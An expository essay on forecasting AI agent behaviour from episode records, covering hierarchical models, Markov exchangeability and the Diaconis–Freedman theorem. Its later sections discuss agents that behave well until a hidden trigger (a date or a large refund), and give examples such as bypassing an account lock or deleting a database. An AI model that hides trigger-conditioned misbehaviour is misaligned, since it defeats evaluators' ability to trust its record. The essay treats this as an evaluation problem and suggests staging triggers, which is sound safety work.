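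### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Luettgau and colleagues applied partial pooling to question-answering tests and to agents. Because the tests had thousands of questions, the estimates for each subject stayed close to the raw averages, as expected from the shrinkage formula, but the uncertainty intervals were wider than the usual standard errors.

Their agent data came from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. Four models attempted 165 tasks with about ten repeats per task, giving 11,650 observations. On most tasks a model either always passed or always failed, so the authors gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared Beta distribution. All-or-nothing results imply high dispersion in these rates, so a single attempt is strong evidence about the next attempt at the same task. With Beta(0.6, 0.4), for example, one success raises the forecast from 0.60 to 0.80.

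One attempt at a task can still give a misleading picture of how often an agent solves it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested an agent on 15 tasks. The agent failed four of them in a single run that always used the most probable token, but it solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 randomly sampled runs.

The later paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, compared hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could suggest false differences between models. On the agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups. This stability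 is useful when episodes are expensive to run, but it doesn't prove accuracy, since a strong prior would also keep estimates stable.

Resampling can also account for the grouping, without a Bayesian model. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software, proposes resampling scenarios first, then configurations, and then individual runs. Resampling only the runs would treat them as independent and greatly understate the uncertainty. The US standards agency NIST compared regression models that include such group effects with methods that avoid regression. Both gave similar accuracy estimates, and well-specified regression models measured the uncertainty more efficiently but required more assumptions.

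### What follows the model, the task and the harness

All these methods assume the groups are already known. An observer with records from several models, harnesses and tasks needs to know which of these differences affect behaviour. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) has the largest relevant dataset. Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, removed unsuitable ones and sampled at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness. They analysed the remaining 27,803, which covered 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 categories of task.

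They measured 318 features of each trajectory. Of these, 211 concerned actions, such as how often planning follows evaluation, and 107 concerned wording, such as how often the agent writes "we". For each feature they estimated the average effect of each task category and each harness, subtracted those effects, and applied three tests in turn:

| Test | Features that remained |
|---|---|
| The same model behaves consistently within one category of task | 179 |
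| Differences between models carry over to other categories | 118 |
| At least 10% of the remaining variation lies between models | 79 |

For the 79 features that passed all three tests, the model accounted for 10% to 49% of the remaining variation. It accounted for 24% of the remaining variation in the chance that one planning step follows another, so about three quarters was between trajectories of the same model. Knowing the model therefore helps only modestly in forecasting a single episode, although averages over many episodes differ reliably between models. Wording was more closely tied to the model than actions were, with 48 of the 107 wording features passing all three tests, compared with 31 of the 211 action features.

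Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of behaviour depends on the task or the harness, because they subtracted both effects before measuring the model's share. Their second test gives some indirect evidence about tasks, since it eliminated 61 features on which models behaved consistently within a category but did not differ in the same way across categories. Even a feature that passed may have very different levels in different tasks. For example, a model that plans more than other models in both coding and customer service may still plan far more in coding than in customer service. This supports putting different kinds of task in separate groups linked by a joint prior.

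The evidence on harnesses is more limited. The statistical model assumes that a harness shifts every AI model's behaviour by the same amount, so any effect specific to one pairing of model and harness is counted as unexplained variation. The researchers also had to drop harnesses that had run only one model, because they could not separate the harness's effect from the model's. An observer who has seen a model in only one harness has the same problem, and would be wise to treat a new harness as a new group.

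The action features also depend on labels that a language model assigned to each step. A person also labelled 56 of the steps, and agreement with the model was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall pattern was more stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one category of task each time, they always found the same two broad dimensions of action: how much an agent plans, and how much it analyses before acting.

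### Grouping as a judgement of analogy

Statistics of this kind can help an observer choose the groups, but the choice also requires judgement. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts two views of where symmetry assumptions come from. In his early work, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that rationality required these assumptions whenever one knew nothing about the underlying structure. De Finetti thought they were personal judgements that presuppose some knowledge of the situation. On his view, an observer who groups all refunds together is claiming that the differences between them don't matter for the forecast, and someone who knows the payment system better might reasonably disagree.

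De Finetti regarded partial exchangeability as a form of reasoning by analogy. Huttegger illustrates it with the metals osmium, platinum and rhodium, which share important chemical properties. If osmium and rhodium conduct electricity, platinum probably does too. The joint prior determines how strong the analogy is, and the analogy matters less as direct evidence about platinum builds up.

Huttegger also asks what to do if the dependence between kinds never fades, and derives a rule for that case. For two kinds, the probability that the next episode of kind 1 has a particular outcome, such as success, is

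$$\frac{a+k_1+\beta k_2}{A+m_1+\beta m_2}$$

Here k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> count how often that outcome occurred in each kind, and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the total numbers of episodes. The outcome has prior weight a, and A is the sum of the prior weights of all outcomes. The constant β sets how much an episode of kind 2 counts towards a forecast for kind 1. (The derivation needs at least three possible outcomes, or an extra assumption if there are two.)

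With prior weights of 1 and β set to zero, the refund agent's forecast probability of success on a dispute is 17/42, or 0.40. If each routine refund counts as half a dispute, the forecast is 44/72, or 0.61. It would stay near 0.61 however many more episodes arrived in the same proportions, even if disputes kept succeeding only 40% of the time. A permanent analogy of this kind generally violates partial exchangeability. It makes sense only if a lasting connection makes each new refund informative about the next dispute, and two kinds of task with separate fixed success rates have no such connection.

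Groups can be too broad, as when refunds and disputes share one, or too narrow, as when every task is its own group and most groups contain one episode or none. Nested groups are a compromise. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) places subdomains within domains and domains within an overall assessment of the model, and uses the result to predict success on a given number of future tasks. The observer also has to be able to assign an episode to its group before the episode starts, which is possible for "disputed charges" but not for "episodes in which the agent got stuck".

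An observer can use held-out data to test a grouping of tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks, fitted one model that treated the tasks separately and another that partially pooled them. The researchers chose the pooled model because of its estimated accuracy on left-out observations. An observer of an agent can test forecasts for familiar kinds of task by leaving out single episodes. To test forecasts for a new kind, the observer has to leave out every episode of one kind and predict them from the other kinds.

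Each kind of task still has too many possible trajectories to count, but the observer can learn more from the same records by grouping individual steps according to what precedes them. Steps that follow "retrying" form one group, and steps that follow "working" form another.

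## Markov exchangeability and the Diaconis–Freedman theorem

An observer who sorts steps by the state before them can reduce a record to its transition counts. A transition count is the number of times a sequence moves from one given state to another. The reduction costs nothing if the sequence is Markov exchangeable, meaning that its probability depends only on its first state and its transition counts. In symbols,

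$$P(X_0=x_0,\ldots,X_n=x_n)=P(X_0=y_0,\ldots,X_n=y_n)$$

whenever x<sub>0</sub> = y<sub>0</sub> and both sequences contain the same number of moves from i to j, for every pair of states i and j.

Here are two courses that a refund episode might take:

- working → working → retrying → working → success
- working → retrying → working → working → success

Each contains one move from "working" to "working", one from "working" to "retrying", one from "retrying" to "working" and one from "working" to "success". The refund agent's transition matrix gives both a probability of 0.0125. Any other Markov chain also makes them equally probable, because it multiplies the same four transition probabilities in a different order.

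Markov exchangeability is a weaker assumption than exchangeability of the steps. If the steps are exchangeable, three steps of "working" followed by two of "retrying" must be as probable as the same five steps in strict alternation. Markov exchangeability lets the two probabilities differ because the sequences have different transition counts, so an observer who assumes only Markov exchangeability can believe that retries tend to come in runs.

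Fortini and Petrone (2014), in *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains*, note that two sequences with the same first state and transition counts also have the same length, last state and number of visits to each state. Markov exchangeability therefore requires equal probabilities only for sequences that are reorderings of each other. It still simplifies forecasting a good deal, because many sequences share the same transition counts. Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, shows that sequences of n steps with two labels and a fixed start have only 1 + n(n − 1)/2 different sets of transition counts. The 512 ten-step sequences that begin with "working" therefore fall into 46 classes, and all the sequences in a class have the same probability. One class, with three moves from "working" to "working" and two of each of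 the other three kinds of move, contains 30 sequences.

### The theorem of 1980

A process is recurrent if it returns to its starting state infinitely often with probability one. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. (They called the condition "partial exchangeability", a term de Finetti had already used for episodes of several kinds.) For a process that starts in a known state, the probability of a sequence with transition counts T<sub>ij</sub> is then

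$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i,j} q_{ij}^{\,T_{ij}}\,d\mu(Q)$$

where Q is a transition matrix with entries q<sub>ij</sub> and μ is a probability distribution over such matrices. The formula has the same form as de Finetti's, with an unknown matrix in place of the unknown success rate. The observer must forecast as if someone had drawn a matrix from μ and then run a single Markov chain with it.

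As the observer sees more moves out of a state, the proportion that go to each next state converges to the corresponding entry of Q with probability one. As with success rates, μ describes the observer's uncertainty about the limit.

The process is usually not a Markov chain for this observer, because earlier moves are evidence about Q and so change the forecast even when the current state is the same. Fortini and Petrone show that the forecast depends on the past only through the current state and the transition counts.

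### Episodes as blocks

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Any Markov chain gives equal probability to any two sequences with the same starting state and transition counts, and averaging over chains preserves this equality.

To prove the other half, Diaconis and Freedman cut the sequence each time it returns to its first state. Each block begins in that state and does not contain it again, and recurrence guarantees infinitely many blocks. Swapping two complete blocks leaves all the transition counts unchanged, because every block begins in the same state and leads back to it. The blocks are therefore exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem they are independent draws from an unknown distribution over blocks.

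It remains to show that this distribution comes from a Markov chain. Take two blocks that both pass through "retrying":

- start → working → retrying → working → success
- start → working → working → retrying → failure

If we swap what follows "retrying" in the two blocks, the short opening leads to failure and the long one to success. The combined transition counts don't change, so the new pair has the same probability as the old one. This also holds conditional on the distribution over blocks, though that takes a separate argument. Because the blocks are independent given their distribution, the equality means that what follows "retrying" can't depend on what came before it, which is the Markov property.

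An agent's episodes are blocks of this kind. The observer can put the label "start" before each episode and join the episodes end to end, so that "success" and "failure" both lead back to "start". The joined record is recurrent as long as every episode ends and new ones keep arriving. The theorem applies to this record rather than to a single episode, which is not recurrent because it stops for good at "success" or "failure".

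If the joined record is Markov exchangeable, the episodes are exchangeable, but the converse does not hold. Markov exchangeability adds the claim that one unknown transition matrix governs every step of every episode. This claim lets an observer combine evidence from steps inside different trajectories.

### What follows each state

The same assumption has another form, which is easier to judge. For each state, list what came after each visit to it. The three invented refund episodes from the start, followed by a fourth, give these rows:

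| State | What followed each visit, in order |
|---|---|
| start | working, working, working, … |
| working | working, working, success, working, retrying, success, retrying, … |
| retrying | working, retrying, failure, … |
| success | start, start, … |
| failure | start, … |

De Finetti conjectured in 1959 that such rows could be used to characterise mixtures of Markov chains. Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002) confirmed this in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, proving that a process is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains if and only if its rows are partially exchangeable. The rows group states by the previous state, just as whole episodes were grouped by kind of task. Each row has its own unknown distribution, which is one row of the matrix Q, and a joint prior connects these distributions.

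An observer can therefore ask whether the order within a row matters. Fortini and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the preceding outcome is relevant but the time order of steps with the same preceding outcome is not. For the refund agent, that again means treating a fifth consecutive retry like a first.

The condition on rows does not need a separate assumption of recurrence, because it implies recurrence. Without recurrence it is stronger than Markov exchangeability. Fortini and colleagues give an example that translates easily into agent terms. Suppose an agent takes one of these two paths, each with probability 1/2, and stays in "done" forever:

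- working → retrying → working → working → done
- working → working → retrying → working → done

The paths have equal counts and equal probabilities, so the process is Markov exchangeable. But the entries of the row for "working" are not exchangeable, because the agent never works again after "done", so "done" always comes last in that row.

### The rule for the next state

The simplest forecasting rule for a Markov exchangeable process is

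$$P(\text{next state is } j\mid \text{current state is } i)=\frac{a_{ij}+T_{ij}}{A_i+N_i}$$

where a<sub>ij</sub> is a prior weight for the move from i to j, T<sub>ij</sub> is its transition count, A<sub>i</sub> is the total prior weight for moves out of i, and N<sub>i</sub> is the number of earlier visits to i. With two possible next states and weights of 1, it is Laplace's rule of succession.

In the three refund episodes, the agent moved from "working" seven times: three times to another "working" step, twice to "retrying" and twice to "success". If the four labels other than "start" each have a prior weight of 1, the forecast probabilities after "working" are 4/11 for "working", 3/11 for "retrying", 3/11 for "success" and 1/11 for "failure". The agent visited "retrying" only three times and never moved from it to "success", but the forecast probability of that move is still 1/7. If the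 observer defined the labels so that a retry can't lead directly to success, that move's prior weight should be zero, and the other three moves then each have probability 1/3.

Fortini and Petrone, in their later review, describe how Sandy Zabell derived the rule for a finite number of states. Zabell assumed recurrence, Markov exchangeability, and that the forecast for a move depends only on how often the agent has made that move and how often it has left the state where that move starts. The corresponding prior is a separate Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, for each row of the matrix. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits agent trajectories with smoothed counts of the same kind and also uses Dirichlet distributions for its uncertainty intervals.

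With this prior, moves out of one state give no information about moves out of another, though sometimes they should. Suppose a working agent starts to retry with probability 0.1 when the payment provider is the reliable one, and a retry then fails with probability 0.1. With the other provider, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. If the observer considers the two providers equally likely, the forecast probability that a retry fails is 0.30. If the agent's first move out of "working" is to "retrying", the posterior probability of the worse provider rises to 0.80 and the forecast to 0.42, before the observer has seen the result of any retry. This observer is still Markov exchangeable, like one who uses separate rows, but has a different μ.

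An observer can also start from a forecasting rule and check whether it is Markov exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone give a test for rules that use only the current state and the counts of moves out of it. The forecast probability that the next two visits to a state lead to y and then z must equal the probability for z and then y. The rule above passes this test. For example, after "working", "retrying" then "failure" has probability 3/11 × 1/12, which equals the 1/11 × 3/12 for the reverse order. A rule that gives more weight to recent moves is not Markov exchangeable, because its forecasts depend on the order of past moves as well as their counts. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It defines a transformer (the usual type of neural network in such models) as "in-context 1-Markov exchangeable" if its successive predictions combine into a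 Markov exchangeable law.

### An agent that always retries exactly once

Recurrence is more than a technicality. Take an agent that calls a search tool, always repeats the call exactly once, and then submits its answer. Suppose that its log shows "submit" at every later step:

call → call → submit → submit → submit → …

Markov exchangeability requires equal probability only for sequences with the same starting state and the same transition counts. No other sequence shares both with this one, so the process satisfies the condition trivially.

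Yet no mixture of Markov chains can describe this agent. If a chain repeats "call" with probability p, it makes exactly two calls and then submits with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A mixture averages these probabilities, so it can't exceed 1/4 either, but the agent makes exactly two calls and then submits with probability 1. The theorem doesn't apply because the agent never returns to "call". Di Cecco, citing Diaconis and Freedman, notes that processes with two states have no other type of exception. Every infinite Markov exchangeable process of this kind that begins in a given state is a mixture of recurrent chains and of fixed paths that stay in the first state for a while, switch once and never switch back.

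Restarting the agent after each submission makes the process recurrent:

call → call → submit → call → call → submit → …

All episodes are now identical, so they are certainly exchangeable. But the first two episodes have the same start and transition counts as this sequence:

call → call → call → submit → call → submit

Both sequences have two moves from "call" to "call", two from "call" to "submit" and one from "submit" to "call". The agent never makes three calls in one episode and one in the next, so the reordered sequence has probability zero. Markov exchangeability therefore fails, so by the theorem the process cannot be a mixture of Markov chains.

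An observer who counts transitions anyway will find that half of all calls lead to another call. The resulting chain predicts one call in half of future episodes, two in a quarter and more than two in the rest. More data won't correct these predictions, because the observed proportion does converge to one half. An observer who counts whole episodes soon expects two calls almost every time. A test that compares the record with reorderings that have the same transition counts can expose the problem.

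### Longer memory

The restarted agent's next state can be predicted from its last two. After "submit, call" it calls again, after "call, call" it submits, and after "call, submit" it starts a new episode with a call. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) treats exchangeability and Markov exchangeability as the cases k = 0 and k = 1 of a family called k-Markov exchangeability. The restarted agent meets the condition for k = 2, which is that the probability of a sequence depends only on its first two states and on how often each run of three states occurs.

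A longer memory requires estimating many more probabilities. With ten labels, a chain with a memory of one state has 90 free probabilities, one with a memory of two has 900, and one with a memory of five has 900,000. An agent that always made exactly ten calls would need a memory of ten states under this scheme, but a memory of one would be enough if the calls were labelled "first call", "second call" and so on.

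Many combinations of states never occur, so a record does not need to cover them. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a language model that reads at most K tokens as a chain with a memory of K tokens. This is equivalent to an ordinary Markov chain with about T<sup>K</sup> states, where T is the vocabulary size. The paper argues that if only b tokens can plausibly follow any given text, the number of states that matter is nearer T × b<sup>K−1</sup>. For an agent with ten labels and three plausible next steps, a memory of ten states would mean about 200,000 combinations instead of ten billion, but that is still far more than most records could cover.

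### The whole context as the state

At the extreme, an observer could define the state as the agent's entire context, meaning all the instructions, actions and results it has seen so far. If the agent keeps its history from one episode to the next, the context only grows, and no state occurs twice. Because the contexts can appear only from shortest to longest, no sequence has a reordering with the same transition counts, and every probability law is therefore Markov exchangeable.

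Every law can also be written as a mixture of Markov chains, but this mixture is useless. Each complete path drawn from the law gives one component, the deterministic chain that follows that path with probability 1. Two such chains might agree that the agent handles a thousand refunds correctly, but differ in whether it then deletes the customer database or never deletes anything. The record of those refunds fits both chains equally well, so the observer can't use it to choose between them. In the forecasting rule, a context that has never occurred has a visit count of zero, so the forecast is the prior.

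A real language model has a limited context window, so it has finitely many possible contexts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) therefore describes it as a finite Markov chain with a long-run distribution over contexts. In principle, some contexts must recur, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow about 10<sup>5000</sup> full contexts, far too many to learn about by counting returns to each one. The paper also finds that models with longer windows need more steps to approach the long-run distribution.

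The theorem does apply if the harness clears the context after each episode, because the empty context then recurs at every restart. Each state is then a partial trajectory, and any distribution over complete trajectories defines a Markov chain on partial ones. Markov exchangeability is therefore equivalent to exchangeability of the episodes. This assumption is easier to defend, but there are again too many trajectories to count.

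### Hidden conditions

The labels may also miss something that isn't in the agent's context, such as which payment provider the shop uses. In a hidden Markov model, each visible label depends only on the current state of an unseen Markov chain. The shop fits this model, with a hidden state made up of the provider, which never changes, and the current label.

Prosdocimi and Finesso (2013) use the form of the assumption that concerns successor rows. In *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures*, they prove that a process satisfying it is a mixture of countably many Markov chains (possibly finitely many) if and only if it is a hidden Markov model with a recurrent hidden chain.

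Most hidden Markov models, however, are not Markov exchangeable. For example, suppose each episode consists of one or more retries, and a retry leads to another with probability 0.1 in an easy episode and 0.9 in a hard one. A pair of episodes with one retry in the first and three in the second has the same transition counts as a pair with two retries in each.

| How difficulty varies | One retry, then three | Two retries, then two |
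|---|---|---|
| One draw for both episodes | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| A new draw for each episode | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |

Easy and hard are equally likely in each draw. If both episodes share one difficulty, the process is a mixture of chains and the two probabilities agree. If the difficulty is drawn anew for each episode, the probabilities differ by a factor of nearly three. The episodes remain exchangeable, but a long run of retries within an episode is then evidence that the episode is hard, so further retries become more likely as the run continues.

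This is probably the usual situation for an agent on mixed tasks, because benchmark results show that tasks differ widely in difficulty. If the observer can recognise hard tasks in advance, using a separate transition matrix for each kind of task would reduce the problem, but differences within each kind would still cause it.

### Finite records

The theorem assumes an infinite sequence. Zaman (1984), in *Urn Models for Markov Exchangeability*, described the basic finite cases with urns. Each state has an urn that contains one ball for each move out of that state, marked with the next state. The first ball is drawn from the first state's urn and not put back, the next is drawn from the urn it names, and so on until all the balls are gone. Some balls have to come last. For example, if an episode ends in "success", the ball that leads there can't be drawn while other moves remain. Di Cecco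 explains that, because of these forced moves, Markov exchangeability and partially exchangeable rows are different conditions for finite sequences. Letting the urns grow does not by itself yield a mixture of Markov chains.

Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, obtained a finite theorem by adding the assumption that the sequence is stationary, meaning that a pattern of states has the same probability wherever in the sequence it falls. If a stationary, Markov exchangeable sequence has n steps and c possible states, then, as Zaman proved, the variation distance between the distribution of its first k steps and some mixture of Markov chains is at most

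$$2(c^2+c+1)\,\frac{k-1}{n-1}\,\bigl(1+\log(n-2)\bigr)$$

For k = 10 the formula gives these values:

| Length of the sequence | Two states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | above 2 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.13 | above 2 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.0019 | 0.030 |

The largest possible variation distance is 2, so a bound above 2 gives no information. For ten of 1,000 exchangeable success-or-failure results, Diaconis and Freedman's bound is 0.04, about 25 times smaller than Zaman's for two states. Zaman's bound also assumes a stationary sequence, and the joined record of an agent's episodes is not quite stationary because it always begins at "start". The bound therefore suits an observer who begins watching at a random moment better than one who has the log from the first episode.

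Assuming that a short record is part of a longer one rules out many Markov exchangeable distributions. Di Cecco found that, for two states, about 48% of the four-step distributions by volume can be extended to ten steps, compared with about 11% of the five-step distributions.

### What the observer still has to supply

The theorem takes the states as given, and a poor choice of states can make its condition false. The agent that always retries exactly once is a simple Markov chain if the labels distinguish the first call from the second, but not if both are labelled "call". Fortini and colleagues remark that merging states generally destroys the Markov property. Splitting states too finely leaves too few visits to each one. The theorem doesn't show how to choose labels between these extremes that suit a given agent.

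The theorem also does not determine the prior. Aswadi and colleagues show how much the prior can vary, using transformers trained on sequences from randomly drawn Markov chains. To find the prior implicit in a trained model, they generate long sequences from an empty prompt and calculate the unknown parameter from each. This works because, by the theorem, the transition matrix is a limit of observable proportions. In a simpler experiment, they trained a model on sequences of zeros and ones generated under a uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the model's generated sequences implied a distribution close to the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

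Transformers trained on a limited set of tasks tend to predict as if only those tasks exist when the set is small, and as if any task of the same type were possible when it is large. Aswadi and colleagues found this shift in the transformers' implied priors. In the Markov chain case, both patterns of prediction correspond to Markov exchangeable laws, but they can give quite different forecasts from the same short record. A human observer can examine a prior in much the same way. Fortini and colleagues suggest considering which transition proportions one would expect in a very long record, and how confidently.

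The theorem guarantees that the observed proportions converge but gives no rate of convergence. The estimate of each row of the matrix improves only when the agent visits the corresponding state, so a long record can contain little evidence about the moves that matter most. If the refund agent meets a locked customer account once in 500 episodes, then 10,000 episodes contain about 20 such cases. With 20 cases, an estimate of 0.30 for the probability that the agent tries to bypass the lock would have a standard error of about 0.10.

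## Whether a symmetry assumption justifies the inference

The representation theorems show only that if an observer judges the episodes exchangeable, consistency requires the observer's forecasts to be mixtures. None of them proves that a real agent's episodes should be judged exchangeable, so a forecaster also needs separate grounds for that judgement.

Exchangeability doesn't guarantee that the observer will learn from the record. Suppose an observer tries to assume nothing by giving every possible sequence of successes and failures the same probability. These beliefs are exchangeable, but they amount to certainty that each episode is an independent toss of a fair coin. After a thousand successes in a row, the observer's forecast for the next episode is still 0.50. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) derives the same result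 for learning in general, where a uniform prior over all possible functions stays uniform on every case not yet seen. To learn, the observer also needs a prior that spreads probability over different success rates.

### De Finetti's subjective reading

For de Finetti, exchangeability expressed what an observer knows, not a physical property of the episodes. Suppose the shop's manager knows that the payment provider changed after episode 60, while an analyst receives the same 100 results shuffled. The manager has good reason to treat episodes 40 and 80 differently, but the analyst has none, because he can't tell which is which. They can therefore agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether the episodes are exchangeable.

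The philosopher Donald Gillies explains the account of probability behind this view in *The subjective theory*. De Finetti measured a person's degree of belief by the price at which they would bet, and required only that the prices be coherent, meaning that no opponent could combine the bets so that the person was certain to lose. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next episode succeeds, and also pays 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails, loses 20 cents either way. Those prices are incoherent, but the manager's and the analyst's beliefs are both coherent.

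Huttegger explains that the resulting justification is relative to the observer's assumptions. An observer who accepts exchangeability and a uniform prior is inconsistent if they reject the rule of succession, but de Finetti's theory gives no grounds for faulting someone who never accepted exchangeability.

### Hume's problem

Bread has nourished people so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* uses this example to introduce a problem that David Hume raised in 1739. Logic can't justify the expectation, because a poisonous loaf involves no contradiction. If we cited the past success of such inferences instead, our argument would be circular, because we would be assuming that the future will resemble the past.

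Exchangeability is a precise version of the symmetry assumption. It implies that swapping episodes 40 and 140 would not change the probability of the whole sequence. An observer who has seen only the first 100 episodes can't check this. Critics therefore object that de Finetti's theorem leaves Hume's problem of induction unsolved, because its assumption of exchangeability itself needs justification.

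Experience with other agents doesn't solve this problem. Even if the last twenty agents all produced exchangeable episodes, an observer who expects the same of the next one is assuming that the agents themselves are exchangeable. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version of this point and conclude that past experience "cannot serve as a root justification" for a learner's starting assumptions.

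Some Bayesians (who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in) have claimed that the rule for updating beliefs solves Hume's problem of induction. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) describes this view, which Colin Howson defended in 2000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simple counterexample in which someone starts out expecting 100 black ravens and then a white one. After seeing 100 black ravens, that person can update correctly and still predict that the next will be white.

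De Finetti's defenders can accept all this. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) argues that subjectivism is valuable because "it locates the hypotheses", making the assumption behind each conclusion visible. Other schools of statistics have to assume something similar. O'Neill (2009) shows in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect* that standard frequentist models can rest on exchangeability too.

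This seems a fair reply, because knowledge of the agent can help answer "would it matter if these two episodes traded places?", while "will the future resemble the past?" is too vague for such knowledge to help. But pure subjectivism has a drawback, which Schwarz (2025) illustrates in *De Finetti's Gambit* with two scientists whose beliefs have different symmetries. From the same observations, one concludes that a radium isotope has a half-life of 42 seconds and the other concludes 42 years. Schwarz suggests declaring the second scientist's starting beliefs irrational, but this requires a standard for priors that de Finetti's theorem does not provide.

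### "Acts well" and "acts well until C"

Nelson Goodman made Hume's problem harder in 1955. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. As long as that date is in the future, every emerald found to be green is also grue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out that the data then support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar example with numbers. One rule returns every number unchanged, and a more complicated rule does the same for 4, 8 and 11 but turns 0 into 9. An observer who has seen only those three results can't tell the rules apart.

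The corresponding hypotheses for an agent are "acts well" and "acts well until C", where C is a condition that has not yet arisen, such as a refund above $10,000 or a particular date. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proves by construction that for any recorded trajectory and answer, there are two possible agents that would both have produced them but would react differently to some change in the evidence.

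Exchangeability rules out some of these hypotheses from the start. If C is "the 99th episode has passed", the agent produces 99 clean episodes and then only failures. That infinite sequence has probability zero under every mixture of i.i.d. episodes, so an observer who takes such a hypothesis seriously has to give it separate weight and give up exchangeability.

Suppose, then, that the observer gives a prior probability of 1% to "clean until C", for one particular C that has not arisen. The other 99% goes to a constant failure rate that ignores C, with a uniform prior over its value. The agent then completes 99 clean episodes. "Clean until C" gave this record a probability of 1. The constant-rate hypothesis gave it 1/100, the average of p<sup>99</sup> over all success rates p. The posterior probability of "clean until C" is therefore

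$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times\frac{1}{100}}\approx 0.50$$

Now suppose the observer puts half of the other weight, 49.5%, on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads only the remaining 49.5% uniformly. The same record gives

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.495+0.495\times\frac{1}{100}}\approx 0.02$$

The difference comes from what each observer considered possible. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, show that n clean episodes favour any hypothesis that predicts a perfect record with certainty over a uniform prior by a factor of n + 1. The uniform prior gives zero probability to the agent never failing. The first observer therefore had only one hypothesis that predicted a perfect record with certainty, "clean until C", and it gained the full factor of 100. The second observer also had "never fails", which started with 49.5 times as much weight as "clean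 until C" and gained by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays at 49.5 to 1 until C arises, however many clean episodes come first.

A less extreme prior gives a result in between. The middle row below uses a Beta(9, 1) prior for the success rate, which has an average failure rate of 10%:

| How the observer spreads the other 99% | "Clean until C" after 99 clean episodes | After 999 |
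|---|---|---|
| Uniformly over failure rates | 50% | 91% |
| Beta(9, 1) on the success rate | 11% | 53% |
| Half on a rate of zero, half uniformly | 2% | 2% |

In the first two rows, good behaviour makes the observer more suspicious. Which row applies also makes a large practical difference. If C arises in the next episode, the episode is clean with probability about 0.49 in the first row and 0.98 in the third.

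Weight on a failure rate of exactly zero is therefore important, and it needs a reason. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving separate weight to a universal law, because Laplace's rule gave such laws less credit than scientists do. For an agent, the best reason would be that the harness makes the act impossible, for example by providing no tool that deletes records. A model that picks its words at random from a probability distribution usually gives even strange actions some small probability. But weight on very low rates has nearly the same effect as weight on zero, because a failure rate of one in 100,000 also makes 99 clean episodes almost certain.

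Whether the greater simplicity of "clean" justifies a low weight for "clean until C" depends on what the observer already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short computer programs, and a program with an extra condition is usually longer. But they accept that length depends on the programming language, and that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. They therefore measure length relative to the information the observer already has. An observer who has read that the developer trained the agent to behave differently after a certain date needs few extra words to describe that trigger.

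It is better to create condition C where possible. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* recommends running the same agent on altered evidence, each time in a fresh environment. A tester could similarly give the refund agent a $10,000 claim, and one clean episode would refute this version of "clean until C". The method works only for conditions that testers think of and can stage convincingly.

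### The game of red or blue

A wrong symmetry assumption can also make an observer confidently wrong about ordinary data, without any hidden trigger. Gillies uses a game called "red or blue" to criticise de Finetti's attempt to replace objective probability with exchangeable beliefs. A score starts at zero, and each toss of a fair coin adds one for heads or subtracts one for tails. The result of each toss is "blue" if the new score is zero or more, and "red" if it is negative. The forecaster sees only the colours.

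Although the tosses are independent, the colours are not, because the score carries over from one go to the next. Once the score is well above zero, it takes many tails to bring it back to zero. All of the first 100 goes have the same colour in about 12% of games, which would practically never happen if the colours were independent and equally likely.

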